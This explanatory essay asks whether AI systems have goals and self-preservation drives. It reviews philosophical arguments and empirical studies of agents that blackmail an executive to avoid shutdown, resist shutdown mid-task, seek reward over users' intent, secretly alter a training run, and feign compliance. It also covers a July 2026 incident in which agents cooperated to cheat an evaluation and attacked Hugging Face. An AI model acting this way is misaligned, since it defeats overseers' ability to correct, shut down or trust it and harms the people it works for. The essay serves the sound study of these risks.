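Animals and people get their goals from natural selection, as an evolved extraterrestrial would. An AI system gets its goals from its training and its user's instructions. Some philosophers think these are therefore not real goals, while others think their origin makes no difference to how the system will behave.

### Predicting a chess computer

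Dennett gave the least demanding account of what a goal is. He pointed out that an engineer could predict a chess computer's next move by tracing the currents through its circuits, though this would take far too long, and a programmer could do it by working through the code. But anyone who knows chess can assume that the computer wants to win and ask which move would help it most. Dennett called this the intentional stance. He argued that if treating something as having beliefs and desires reliably predicts its behaviour, then it has them, and there is no deeper fact to discover about whether it does.

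Attributing a goal to something has to help us predict more than we already could. We already know that a lectern will stay where it is, so describing it as wanting to stay there, as Dennett jokingly did, predicts nothing new. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich make the same point about cocker spaniels in *The Selfish Machine*. People's liking for floppy ears already explains why breeders copy the genes that produce them, so saying that the genes cunningly manipulate the breeders adds nothing.

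By Dennett's standard, a cat, a chess computer and an AI agent all have goals. Someone who knows that an agent is trying to fix a fault in a program can guess that it will read the error messages, without knowing the billions of numbers inside it. We can also use the stance to distinguish final goals from sub-goals, because they lead to different predictions once the final goal is secure, as with the neutered cat and Russell's coffee machine.

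### Goals of one's own

In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow wrote that a torpedo which steers itself towards its target has a purpose. The philosopher Hans Jonas objected that the torpedo only carries out the purpose of the people who fired it. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) he argued that the torpedo has nothing at stake in what happens to it, and that only a being that does can have purposes of its own. A living thing has something at stake because, unlike a stone, which lasts without doing anything, it must keep replacing its own matter to go on existing.

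The biologist Francisco Varela developed a similar view. He started from the idea, worked out with Humberto Maturana, that a living system continually produces its own parts, including its boundary. One of his examples was a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Sugar is just a molecule, and it is food only for a creature that needs it to keep going.

Another biologist, Johannes Jaeger, applied this reasoning to AI in *Artificial Intelligence Is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2024). He argues that organisms can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves, whereas someone else gives an algorithm its target and the environment it works in. Engineers also keep software as separate as possible from the hardware it runs on, while organisms have no such separation. An organism also has to work out what its problems are, while an algorithm starts with problems that someone has already defined. Jaeger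 concludes that artificial "agents" are not really agents and will not become agents by getting better at what they do.

The male redback spider is hard to reconcile with this view. His somersault onto the female's fangs ends his self-maintenance, yet it seems as much his own act as catching a fly. A defender could widen the account to include reproduction, but it would then need a further exception for worker honeybees, which mostly have no young.

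The bigger difficulty is that instrumental convergence requires only that an agent does whatever it expects to bring about a particular outcome, whether or not the goal is its own. A hired guard may not care about the warehouse, and his goal of keeping people out comes entirely from his employer, but that doesn't make him any easier to get past. If a machine can foresee that shutdown would prevent a delivery, and picks its actions by their effect on the delivery, it will avoid shutdown whether or not Jonas would have agreed that it wants anything.

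Jonas and Varela do help explain why self-protection is so pervasive in animals. Almost everything an animal does depends on its body continuing to work, so it has to look after its body whatever else it is doing. A machine's makers and owners can look after the machine for it.

### Goals that end with the game

In a Human Progress essay, Boudry argues against expecting AI systems to want to survive. He accepts the intentional stance as a way of predicting software but warns against taking it too literally. An animal's concern for food and safety persists from one situation to the next, whereas a chess program's goal is confined to a single game, or even a single move. No chess program resists being switched off just before it can deliver checkmate. Boudry thinks designers should limit the goals of more advanced systems in a similar way, by having them pursue a task only while they are running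 and subject to further instructions. Designers could also set a system's reward to zero if it resists shutdown.

The chess program's indifference to being unplugged may come from its narrow view of the world as much as from its narrow goal. It considers only moves on the board, and none of them affects the plug. Omohundro's chess robot has the same goal but also knows about plugs and can act on them, so he expects it to resist. A better test of the two explanations would be a system that understands shutdown, could prevent it, and has a goal that ends with the task.

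The goals of AI agents are much closer to an animal's. Boudry writes that language models respond only when someone queries them. Agents, however, now work on a task for days with little human input, keeping notes so that they can pick up where they left off. Some of their tasks, such as keeping a website running, have no natural end. Their goals therefore now last longer, and an agent in the middle of a long job has the same reason to avoid interruption as Russell's coffee machine.

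But a goal can last a long time and still be easy to change. A night nurse works towards the same end for twelve hours and goes home when her supervisor tells her to. If an agent's goal is to do what its user currently wants, an order to stop changes what the goal requires, however many days the agent has been working. This part of Boudry's argument therefore still holds for long tasks, provided that agents really have conditional goals of this kind. Developers can't guarantee that by writing a rule, because an agent's tendency to obey instructions comes from training, which can also instil tendencies that nobody intended.

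Animals are less single-minded than the contrast suggests. A maturing salmon, for example, stops feeding when its hormones change. Boudry's claim still holds for most animals most of the time, because nobody can change what a hungry wolf wants by giving it an instruction.

### Competition among AI systems

Zador and LeCun argued that machines will not share our drive for dominance because they did not evolve. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, replies that machines are evolving now. He applies the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, they pass on some of their characteristics, and some variants spread faster than others. He argues that AI systems meet all three, because companies build many different systems, each new one keeps features of earlier ones, and customers adopt some more widely than others.

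Hendrycks imagines companies giving their agents broad goals, such as planning a marketing campaign, and limits on how to pursue them. A careful company tells its agents never to break the law, and a less careful one tells them not to get caught. The less careful company's agents do better because they have more options, so other companies copy them. As agents prove reliable, companies stop checking their work and give them bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Agents that persuade their overseers that an off-switch is an unnecessary liability stay in use longer. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential agents will be selfish even if some developers build altruistic ones, because the altruistic ones will be outcompeted.

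Selection could also work much faster on software than on animals. Suppose 1% of the agents in use are of a type that spreads 10% faster per generation than the rest. That type would become the majority after 49 generations. This would take about 1,200 years with human generations of 25 years, but about four years with a new software release every month.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) defines selfish traits as those that expand AI systems' influence at the expense of humans. By this definition, an AI that leaves people jobless by automating their work is selfish, even if it does not know what a human is. A system can be selfish in this sense without wanting anything for itself, just as a swallow can fly south without knowing that the journey will save its life. Selection for such traits could leave people with less control over their future, but this would not show that the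 systems were averse to being switched off.

### Breeding tame machines

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Dogs vary, inherit their temperaments and leave different numbers of puppies, yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people kill aggressive dogs or don't let them breed. The conditions Hendrycks uses don't specify who does the selecting, which Boudry and Friederich think matters most in predicting what selection will produce. They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this definition AI systems are domesticated, since developers decide which ones to build, modify and release.

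The best-known experiment on domestication began in the Soviet Union in 1959, when the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev started breeding silver foxes from fur farms for tameness alone. His colleague Lyudmila Trut reported in 1999 that the team had typically let no more than 5% of the males and about 20% of the females breed, choosing those that reacted best when people tried to touch them. By the tenth generation, 18% of the pups belonged to the tamest class, which sought out people and whimpered for attention. That share rose to 35% by the twentieth generation and to 70 to 80% by the time of Trut's report. The researchers also bred a separate line for aggression, which became more hostile. In 2005 Brian Hare and colleagues found that tame fox pups followed human gestures to hidden food as well as dog puppies did, and better than ordinary fox pups.

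The experiment is strong evidence that selection can quickly make animals friendlier to people without making them less able. The change may have been slower than it appeared, because Kathryn Lord and colleagues later traced the founding stock to Canadian fur farms, where breeders had been handling and selecting foxes for decades. The experiment offers no evidence that selection can remove self-preservation. Tame foxes still eat and avoid injury, and a fox that did neither would have died before anyone could breed from it. Developers have more freedom, because a program can succeed commercially without trying to preserve itself.

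Selecting for tameness also changed traits that nobody was selecting for. Some of the foxes developed floppy ears, curly tails or patchy coats, although Lord and colleagues dispute how many of these changes came from the experiment. Training a model can have similar side effects. Researchers at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, found that training models to show beneficial traits in realistic scenarios also improved their behaviour in areas outside the training. They note that harmful behaviour can spread similarly, as when training on insecure computer code makes a model behave worse in other areas.

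Whether the comparison with breeding is reassuring depends on what the selectors want. Boudry and Friederich stress that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", since people breed some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing. They also consider whether competition might lead companies to select dangerous systems unintentionally. They cite aviation as a counterexample, because it became safer while airlines competed for passengers. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy.

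However, people can select against a trait only if they can detect it. Airlines' customers could see when a plane had crashed, but a model might hide an unwanted trait. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so deception can't explain how selfishness arose. They accept that developers don't fully understand how their systems work, but point out that breeders produced gentle dogs without understanding genetics. Still, a language model may well recognise that it is being tested, whereas the foxes didn't know that their response to the experimenter's hand would decide whether they bred.

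Breeders can also be inconsistent. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) adapts a model from evolutionary economics to a lineage of agent copies that must choose between two objectives without being certain which one selection will reward. All the copies in a generation face the same situation. Suppose a company usually values following instructions to the letter, but in one generation out of four it values getting the job done by any means. In every generation, it doubles the copies that did what it valued and discards the rest. A lineage whose copies always follow instructions would die out the first time the company valued the other objective. A lineage in which three-quarters of the copies follow instructions would grow by about 14% per generation over the long run, the fastest rate for any fixed mixture. The company would end up with agents that disobey a quarter of the time, even though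 it controls their reproduction completely.

### Systems that copy themselves

Boudry and Friederich make an exception for AI systems that copy themselves without human supervision, which they compare to domestic animals that go feral and choose their own mates again. If such systems also varied and competed for computing time and money, blind selection would favour those best at staying in existence and would probably produce the selfish agents that Hendrycks predicts. In his Human Progress essay, Boudry suggests that self-replicating AI should probably be illegal.

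Feral systems would not need to be very intelligent to be dangerous. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes a warning that AI capable of evolving might pose risks long before it surpassed human cognitive abilities. Viruses show how much harm selection can do without intelligence. Highly intelligent systems might be less subject to blind selection. Boudry and Friederich suggest that they would plan their own development rather than leave it to chance.

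If that is right, the systems' own goals would determine what their successors are like, and an agent that plans its successors has the strongest reason to preserve its goals. Boudry and Friederich deliberately leave instrumental convergence out of their paper, so their reply to Hendrycks concerns only self-preservation produced by selection. It doesn't rule out the kind an agent arrives at by reasoning.

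### What training favours

Hendrycks and his critics are mainly concerned with which finished systems people copy. But a kind of selection also takes place while a single model is in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Suppose some way of reasoning appears in a fraction *p* of the attempts. If attempts that use it score *a* on average and the others score *b*, then in the simplest model of selection its share changes at a rate proportional to

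*p*(1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*)

Biologists use the same equation for two competing variants in a population. A rare way of reasoning spreads slowly at first, then quickly, and then slowly again as it nears 100%.

*Physics of RL*, an online essay, uses similar equations to compare two ways a model can earn a high score. It can learn a separate trick for each kind of task, or it can learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which researchers call reward-seeking. On a single kind of task, reward-seeking may win because it works better from the start or because the model gets better at it faster. With many kinds of task, it has a further advantage because practice on one can help with the others.

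For example, suppose practice on one kind of task strengthens a trick specific to that task by 10 units. It also strengthens reward-seeking by 4 units on that task and by 1 unit on every other task. With one kind of task, the trick is stronger, 10 to 4. With eight, reward-seeking gets 4 units from the task itself and 7 from the others, so it is stronger, 11 to 10. If nothing carried over, adding tasks would make no difference.

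According to the essay, the same reasoning could apply to other habits that help with enough tasks, such as seeking power as a means. This kind of convergence would require no insight from the agent. Bostrom's agents pursue resources because they realise that resources would help, whereas a model might pursue them because doing so had helped with many different training tasks. However, the equations don't predict which habit will prevail. A commenter observed that arithmetic also carries over from task to task, though it has nothing to do with reward. Another pointed out that the equations leave out how hard a skill is to learn, and that reward-seeking may not be worth learning if it only works when the model has learned the separate tricks as well.

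Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers tested the framework on several models and training set-ups. They predict that, for a given amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Developers have good reason to make training more varied, since they want agents that can handle many kinds of work.

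Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also suggests that training may reinforce widely applicable habits of thought because they are useful more often. But it gives a reason to doubt that a model would seek reward only as a means to some distant goal. Such a model would need extra reasoning to check whether seeking reward still served that goal. If the answer never changed during training, this reasoning would be unnecessary and might disappear, leaving a model that pursued reward for its own sake.

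### Does a model want its reward?

A system trained with rewards does not necessarily want them. It can earn rewards without any concept of reward, just as a cat can have kittens without any concept of fitness. In one well-known case, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin in a video game, and it learned to run to the right, where the coin usually was. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) criticises the related dogma that we can think of every goal as maximising a reward signal.

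Language models, however, can learn what reward is. Their training text includes descriptions of how developers train models, and coding tasks often contain clues about the tests that will decide the score. A model could therefore aim directly at reward, whereas almost no animal can aim directly at reproductive fitness.

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that pursues a high score and a model that pursues what its users intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards what users intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy learned that graders prefer double quotation marks in computer code and that users prefer single ones, and the other learned the opposite. Both copies then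 wrote code. If each copy uses the quotation marks it learned that graders prefer, the model is seeking reward.

Højmark and colleagues use logic similar to the devaluation test for rats, but they change the model's beliefs about what will earn a reward rather than the reward's value. They have to make the grader's preferences conflict with someone else's because a model might otherwise assume that users want whatever graders reward. To check the method, they trained one model to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please the company's leadership. The method identified the right target in each case.

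They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions tended to side with the grader more than earlier ones. In another test, the model had made its supervisor a promise that it had to break to complete the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believed the grader rewards completing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
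|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour depended much more than the early version's on what it expected the grader to reward. Its belief about the grader made a difference of 78 percentage points, compared with 16 for the early version. When it believed that honesty would be rewarded, the late version kept its promise more often than the early one, so it had not simply become more dishonest.

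The result may not hold for all models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find it. Højmark and colleagues also warn that a model may seek reward in some settings and not in others, which is closer to Boudry's picture of bounded goals than to an animal's constant concern for its safety. But the tendency they measured carried over between many coding tasks, although no user had asked for it. Boudry's contrast fits the goals people give a model better than the habits it acquires in training.

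These habits also affect the argument about domestication. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from reward-hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. A model that considers cheating on a test, but decides against it because the grader would probably notice, is seeking reward without hacking it. The model looks tame to a developer because its motive is hidden. Boudry and Friederich object that deception presupposes selfishness, but their objection doesn't apply here because the model need not care about its own survival.

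Reward-seeking is not on Bostrom's list, and it would not always lead to self-preservation. A reward-seeking model would accept shutdown if it expected a high score for doing so, so Boudry's proposed penalty for resistance could work well as long as the model expected resistance to be noticed and penalized. A model might also seek reward as a means, for example to stop developers from changing its other goals, and that would be a real case of goal preservation. Højmark and colleagues' test doesn't distinguish seeking reward as a means from seeking it for its own sake.

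### Survival behaviour and feeling

None of this settles whether a machine that protects itself minds being switched off. An agent that copies itself to another computer to finish a job may place no value on its survival. Even an agent that valued survival for its own sake might feel nothing, because valuing something in this sense only means pursuing it regardless of what else it brings. Researchers often use "motivation" in this sense for models, and *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* states that the word doesn't mean felt desires. Behaviour isn't conclusive for animals either, as a moth's dive looks the same whether or not the moth is afraid. But mammals have brains and an evolutionary history similar to ours, so it is reasonable to think that a fleeing cat feels something like our fear. A language model has no such brain or history, and because it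 learned from human writing, it could produce a moving plea for its life whether or not it felt anything. A model that accepted shutdown without protest might still feel something, since it might only have learned not to object.

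## What do AI agents do when survival or resources are at stake?

Since 2025, researchers have tested how AI agents behave when they are about to be shut down, or when they may run out of energy or lose computing power. Some agents protected themselves, occasionally by attacking or blackmailing others. Psychologists test whether a rat presses a lever to get food by making the food unattractive and checking whether it presses less. A similar test works for agents. If an agent protects itself only to finish a task, it should stop once survival no longer helps with the task.

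An agent may protect itself because it reasons that it needs to, because training rewarded it for finishing tasks, or because it imitates the people and fictional machines in the text it learned from.

### Agents that can starve

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents run by eight language models in a world based on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation of simple creatures gathering food on a grid. Agents use two units of energy to move and one to stay put, and they die when they run out. They can collect food, give energy away, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompt included these rules but no goal, not even survival.

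In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and two Gemini models attacked in 50%, while the other five models never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83% of trials. The published averages imply only six trials per model, which is a tiny sample.

Masumori and Ikegami see the attacks as evidence of a survival instinct. The attacks are not evidence that survival served some other goal, because the agents had no task to survive for. With no food in the world, killing the other agent could extend the attacker's life by about 20 turns at most.

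In another experiment, the agents had to fetch treasure within 20 steps. With a safe route, seven of the eight models always complied. When the route crossed a poison zone, and the prompt warned that stepping into it would soon be fatal, compliance fell to 33% for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time. Avoiding the poison couldn't help an agent get the treasure, because there was no other route, so the agents that held back were protecting themselves instead of completing the task.

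Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the models absorbed this behaviour from human writing, which is full of reasoning about how to survive. The researchers may have encouraged it with their prompts. They told agents that they could "attack and kill", and in their published sample prompt they asked the agent to describe its thoughts and feelings.

The researchers also tried adding a sentence to tell the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the sentence and one of six with it. They took this as a sign that it had not been treating the original version as a game. But if the sentence had no effect, a gap this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked equally often with and without it. A model that only imitates human writing might also respond to the sentence, because people write differently about games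 and about starvation. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates are a poor guide to how current models behave.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment" gave models a task and signs that they might lose it. In the best-known scenario, Claude had access to a company's emails and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The researchers tested 16 models, and some from every major developer chose harmful actions in at least one scenario. Anthropic's announcement, reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), attributed this to "deliberate strategic reasoning".

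*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) raises two doubts about whether the models were preserving themselves. The scenario made a harmful act the only way to protect the model's goal, so a model that blackmailed may have been solving the problem it was given. Some models also argued from the company's interests instead of their own.

One version of the experiment comes close to the animal psychologist's test. Anthropic's researchers gave the model no explicit goal, and it read in an email that its replacement would have the same priorities. An agent whose only goal was to do its work would have had little reason to resist, yet most models still resorted to blackmail. Some outputs expressed doubt that the replacement really had the same priorities, in which case blackmail could still have served a purpose. Others contained a bare assertion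 that self-preservation was critical, or a made-up rule that allowed it. The researchers suspected a combination of causes.

The blogger thezvi, in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, relays a test suggesting that the self-preservation also depended on a single line of the instructions, about the model's ability to continue pursuing its goals.

### Was Claude playing a part?

Boudry argues in his Human Progress essay that Claude was continuing a story. Language models are very good at extending a narrative, and the narrative in this scenario led strongly towards blackmail. It presented the shutdown as a kind of death, and colleagues wrote about it as if a friend were facing execution. He quotes Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, who says a model in a scenario about a rogue AI will write like a rogue AI, just as it would write romance in a romance novel. Boudry accepts that role-play can still do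 harm if the model has access to real emails and bank accounts.

In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of the samples in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that the situation was a test. This seems to count against the view that the model was just playing a part. If it was, we might expect it to blackmail at least as often when it knew that the scenario was invented. But a model that recognises a test may also behave better because it expects someone to judge it. The gap is a reason not to dismiss the blackmail as harmless fiction, but it doesn't show that Claude blackmailed to survive.

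The best evidence for Boudry's reading comes from Anthropic's later work. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) say they now favour the explanation that the company's later training failed to remove an existing tendency to blackmail, rather than accidentally encouraging it. Reinforcement learning did not make the behaviour worse in their experiments, and Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, which taught it little about how to act as an agent. They think Claude took the blackmail scenario for the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI characters, mostly from science fiction.

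They tested this by training a model on invented stories about AIs that behave well, none of them about blackmail. Harmful behaviour fell significantly. With a larger set that also included documents about Claude's intended character, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. These results fit imitation, but the stories might also have given the model better values, which would deter a strategic blackmailer too. Another of their results is harder to explain as strategy. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. Changing an agent's name doesn't change its strategic reasons for sabotage, but it can greatly change the behaviour of a model that is playing a character.

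Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on examples of good conduct had little effect unless the examples included reasons. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced the average rate of harmful behaviour across three scenarios from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised people on their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well. So even if Claude learned to blackmail from fiction, training in ethical reasoning changed its behaviour in the scenario.

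### Shutdown in the middle of a task

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes shutdown tests that Palisade Research first reported in 2025. Thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, requesting each one with a command. Partway through, they learned that the next request would run a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered further problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 did so in 88 to 95% of runs.

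Thorstad finds this unsurprising, because the models had been told to finish a task and had no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. He finds it more surprising that instructions to allow the shutdown did not always work. They cut resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told to accept shutdown even if this interfered with its task. Its rate fell to 2% only when it was told to put shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

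Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar experiment to find out why models resist shutdown. They used a stricter measure, counting Gemini 2.5 Pro as complying only if it requested the next problem immediately. It did so in 7% of runs without advance notice, and in 84% when the instructions had told it to allow a shutdown. Its written reasoning often included attempts to find a way to finish the maths, or speculation that getting around the shutdown might be the real puzzle. When the team made it clear that shutdown took priority over the maths and explained how to comply, Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs. It did so again when the team added that they would wipe the model and replace it with a newer one, which is where a fear of death should have been most visible. The clarified instructions also stopped all resistance in o3 and o4-mini.

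The team also ran a version in which the shutdown notice arrived after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models complied every time. In this experiment, the models stopped resisting when resistance no longer served the task, as the animal psychologist's test requires of a means to an end. A learned habit of finishing what one has started would produce the same result, so this doesn't show that the models reasoned their way to resistance. But it is strong evidence against the idea that they valued survival for its own sake.

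The DeepMind team concluded that ambiguous instructions explain the behaviour. In the online discussion, a critic replied that this explanation is compatible with instrumental convergence, which predicts that a model will resist shutdown if it has maths to finish. The critic added that a model that obeys a clear order may simply care more about orders than about maths. One of the DeepMind researchers agreed that the models might be reasoning this way about a particular task, but he was more worried about goals that persist across tasks and saw no evidence of those here. Palisade's researchers have also said that they never interpreted the behaviour as a survival drive.

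The two sides therefore agree on most of the facts. The experiment is fairly good evidence for the modest version of the thesis, that an agent protects itself for as long as a given job requires. Thorstad mainly objects to drawing broader conclusions from it. The study used a single task in which nobody could come to harm, and he thinks most of the results for models other than Grok 4 count against widespread resistance.

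Palisade's researchers suggested that reinforcement learning on maths and coding may be partly responsible for self-protection in AI models, according to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026). This would fit the expectation that selection for finished tasks favours self-protection. Other kinds of training can also instil it. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on single answers to questions such as "Are you alive?". In some of the answers, the AI explained that a shutdown would waste unfinished work and what it had learned about its users. Models trained on these answers went on to argue against shutdown in longer conversations. They had learned the reasons along with the conclusion, so an agent's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence that reasoning led to that behaviour.

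### Do current models still do this?

The original blackmail result no longer describes Anthropic's newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed, but Anthropic had trained it on very similar scenarios. In unfamiliar ones, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges substantial progress on blackmail but describes other failures in newer models. In one scenario, an AI company plans a training run to which its AI agent has objected. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the run in 11 of 20 trials, while ten other models never did so in 200. Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures, so these figures don't show how often models would do this in ordinary use.

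The broadest evidence on recent models comes from SurvAIval, in which a simulated person asks an agent to make a decision about itself. The 142 scenarios cover nine types of decision, including whether to accept shutdown or retraining, give up computing power, hand work over to a replacement or report a mistake. In one, an AI research assistant learns that stopping for a security update would mean permanent deletion. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, in that role, wrote that it would keep running in the background and never used its shutdown tool.

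Across 15 models, Zhang and colleagues found self-preservation in 26% of episodes, and in 70% of those the person did not get the outcome they needed. In 43% of the cases, the agent appeared to comply but never took the step it had promised or claimed to have taken. Agents showed self-preservation in 69% of episodes about giving up access or computing power, which come closest to testing whether they hold on to resources. These rates depend on a broad definition of self-preservation that covers any behaviour that delays the outcome, including handing the decision back to the person.

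Zhang and colleagues also varied the scenarios to see what made agents protect themselves. When agents faced restriction instead of deletion, the share of episodes in which they blocked the outcome fell from 24% to 12%. Only this change reduced the cases in which agents gave their own fate as a reason, while four other changes reduced the cases in which they gave the task as a reason. The stated reasons may not be the real ones, but the pattern suggests two partly separate tendencies, and only the one concerned with the task looks like instrumental convergence.

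The differences between models were larger than either effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro protected itself in 64% of episodes and the newer Gemini 4 Argon in 4%. If the newer model is also more intelligent, this is evidence that intelligence alone doesn't produce self-preservation, though one pair of models can't settle the question.

### What did the July 2026 agents want?

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents cooperated, without permission, to cheat on an evaluation run by OpenAI, and about 700 of them attacked an outside company, Hugging Face. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

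Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, has stressed that the agents often tried to help their "peers" or make the group more capable in general, even when this did nothing for their own tasks. If she is right, they were acquiring resources for whatever use might come up, which is close to what Bostrom predicts. A commenter on her account proposed the simpler explanation that each system was trying very hard to complete its task and found that cooperation and concealment helped.

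Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) has evidence for both views. The investigators had other AI agents classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons. Of the 100, 97 wanted information about the automatic scorer or access to it, 89 were looking for solutions or records of other attempts, 66 had a broader interest in infrastructure or login details, and 21 wanted to help peers or the group. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

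Scores were evidently the agents' main concern. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and most of the group's projects aimed at getting the scorer to pass them anyway. The agents also acted on their beliefs about the scorer even when those beliefs were wrong, putting enormous effort into defeating a check that OpenAI was not using. Nothing had rewarded that effort during the evaluation, so it looks more like reasoning from a belief than a habit.

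Some of the agents' interest in general capabilities also appeared to be instrumental. One agent, which coordinated much of the group's other work, hoped the attack would give it some control over its task. It seems to have lost interest when the agents it sent to investigate found no connection. An agent that wanted access for its own sake would have had reason to continue.

But concern for their own scores can't explain why agents shared discoveries that were of no use to them. Some remarked in their reasoning that the work would help others and not themselves. Cotra's view is right about these cases, but they don't show where the helpfulness came from, and the investigators did not look into it. One researcher noted that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain situations, and some may have mistaken other agents' requests for instructions.

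The agents often recognised that the attack went beyond their task, and sometimes questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. Thorstad suggested that an agent capable of defeating humanity might also understand why it shouldn't. These agents were far less capable than the one he described, but they show that an AI can recognise an ethical objection and proceed anyway.

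### Agents that gave up their own runs

Some of the group's experiments could ruin the chances of the agent that ran them. Agents volunteered for these experiments or gave in to pressure from others. Redwood Research reports that several crashed, broke or ended their own runs while giving the others useful information. They mainly gave up the chance to finish their tasks.

Many of the agents thought they had little to lose. Several believed that the scorer would disqualify them whatever they did, and one described its own prospects as "already near zero" before concluding that sacrifice was rational. Suppose such an agent gives up a 2% chance of passing to run an experiment that raises the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. The others gain three passes on average, and the agent loses 0.02 of a pass. It should go ahead if it values another agent's pass at more than 1/150 of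 its own. Slight concern for the others is therefore enough, but an agent with none would have no reason to volunteer. A similar calculation explains why a honeybee stings.

Agents with more to lose could be more careful. One agent, the first to propose a type of risky experiment, prepared to run it but then decided that the danger to its own task outweighed what the group would learn. Another had a very large budget left and hesitated to end its run, but agreed after others urged it to.

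Bostrom expects software that can be copied to accept the loss of one copy if its goals will still be pursued. The clearest match in the July incident is an agent that was running short of budget when it met another with the same task and far more budget. It handed over its notes so that the other agent could continue the research, and it did not try to outlast that agent.

The agents that sacrificed themselves for others fit the prediction less well. About 95% of the agents were copies of a single model, but that did not give them the same goal. If each agent wanted its own task to pass, another agent's success at a different task would not achieve that. Bostrom's argument applies to these sacrifices only if the agents wanted the whole group to succeed, or saw the group's methods as a way to complete their own tasks.

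Imitation may also explain this behaviour. The agents wrote about altruism, fairness and keeping commitments, and one asked another to accept "permadeath", a video game term for permanent death. In University of California research reported by Fortune (2026), models acted to protect other models from shutdown. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying the human instinct to save others, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. In July, however, agents pressed one another to take risks that could end their runs, so any solidarity they had was more with the group than with its individual members.

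The blackmail experiment fits Bostrom's point about copies much worse. Most models resisted replacement even by a system with the same priorities, though such a replacement should matter little to a program that cares only about its goals. It would matter a lot to a human, who has no copies, and a model that learned about death from human writing might respond as a human would. Researchers could separate the two explanations by letting an agent choose whether to end its own run or that of an identical copy, when the task is equally likely to succeed either way. An agent that followed Bostrom's reasoning would have no preference, while one that had learned from people to fear death would tend to spare itself.
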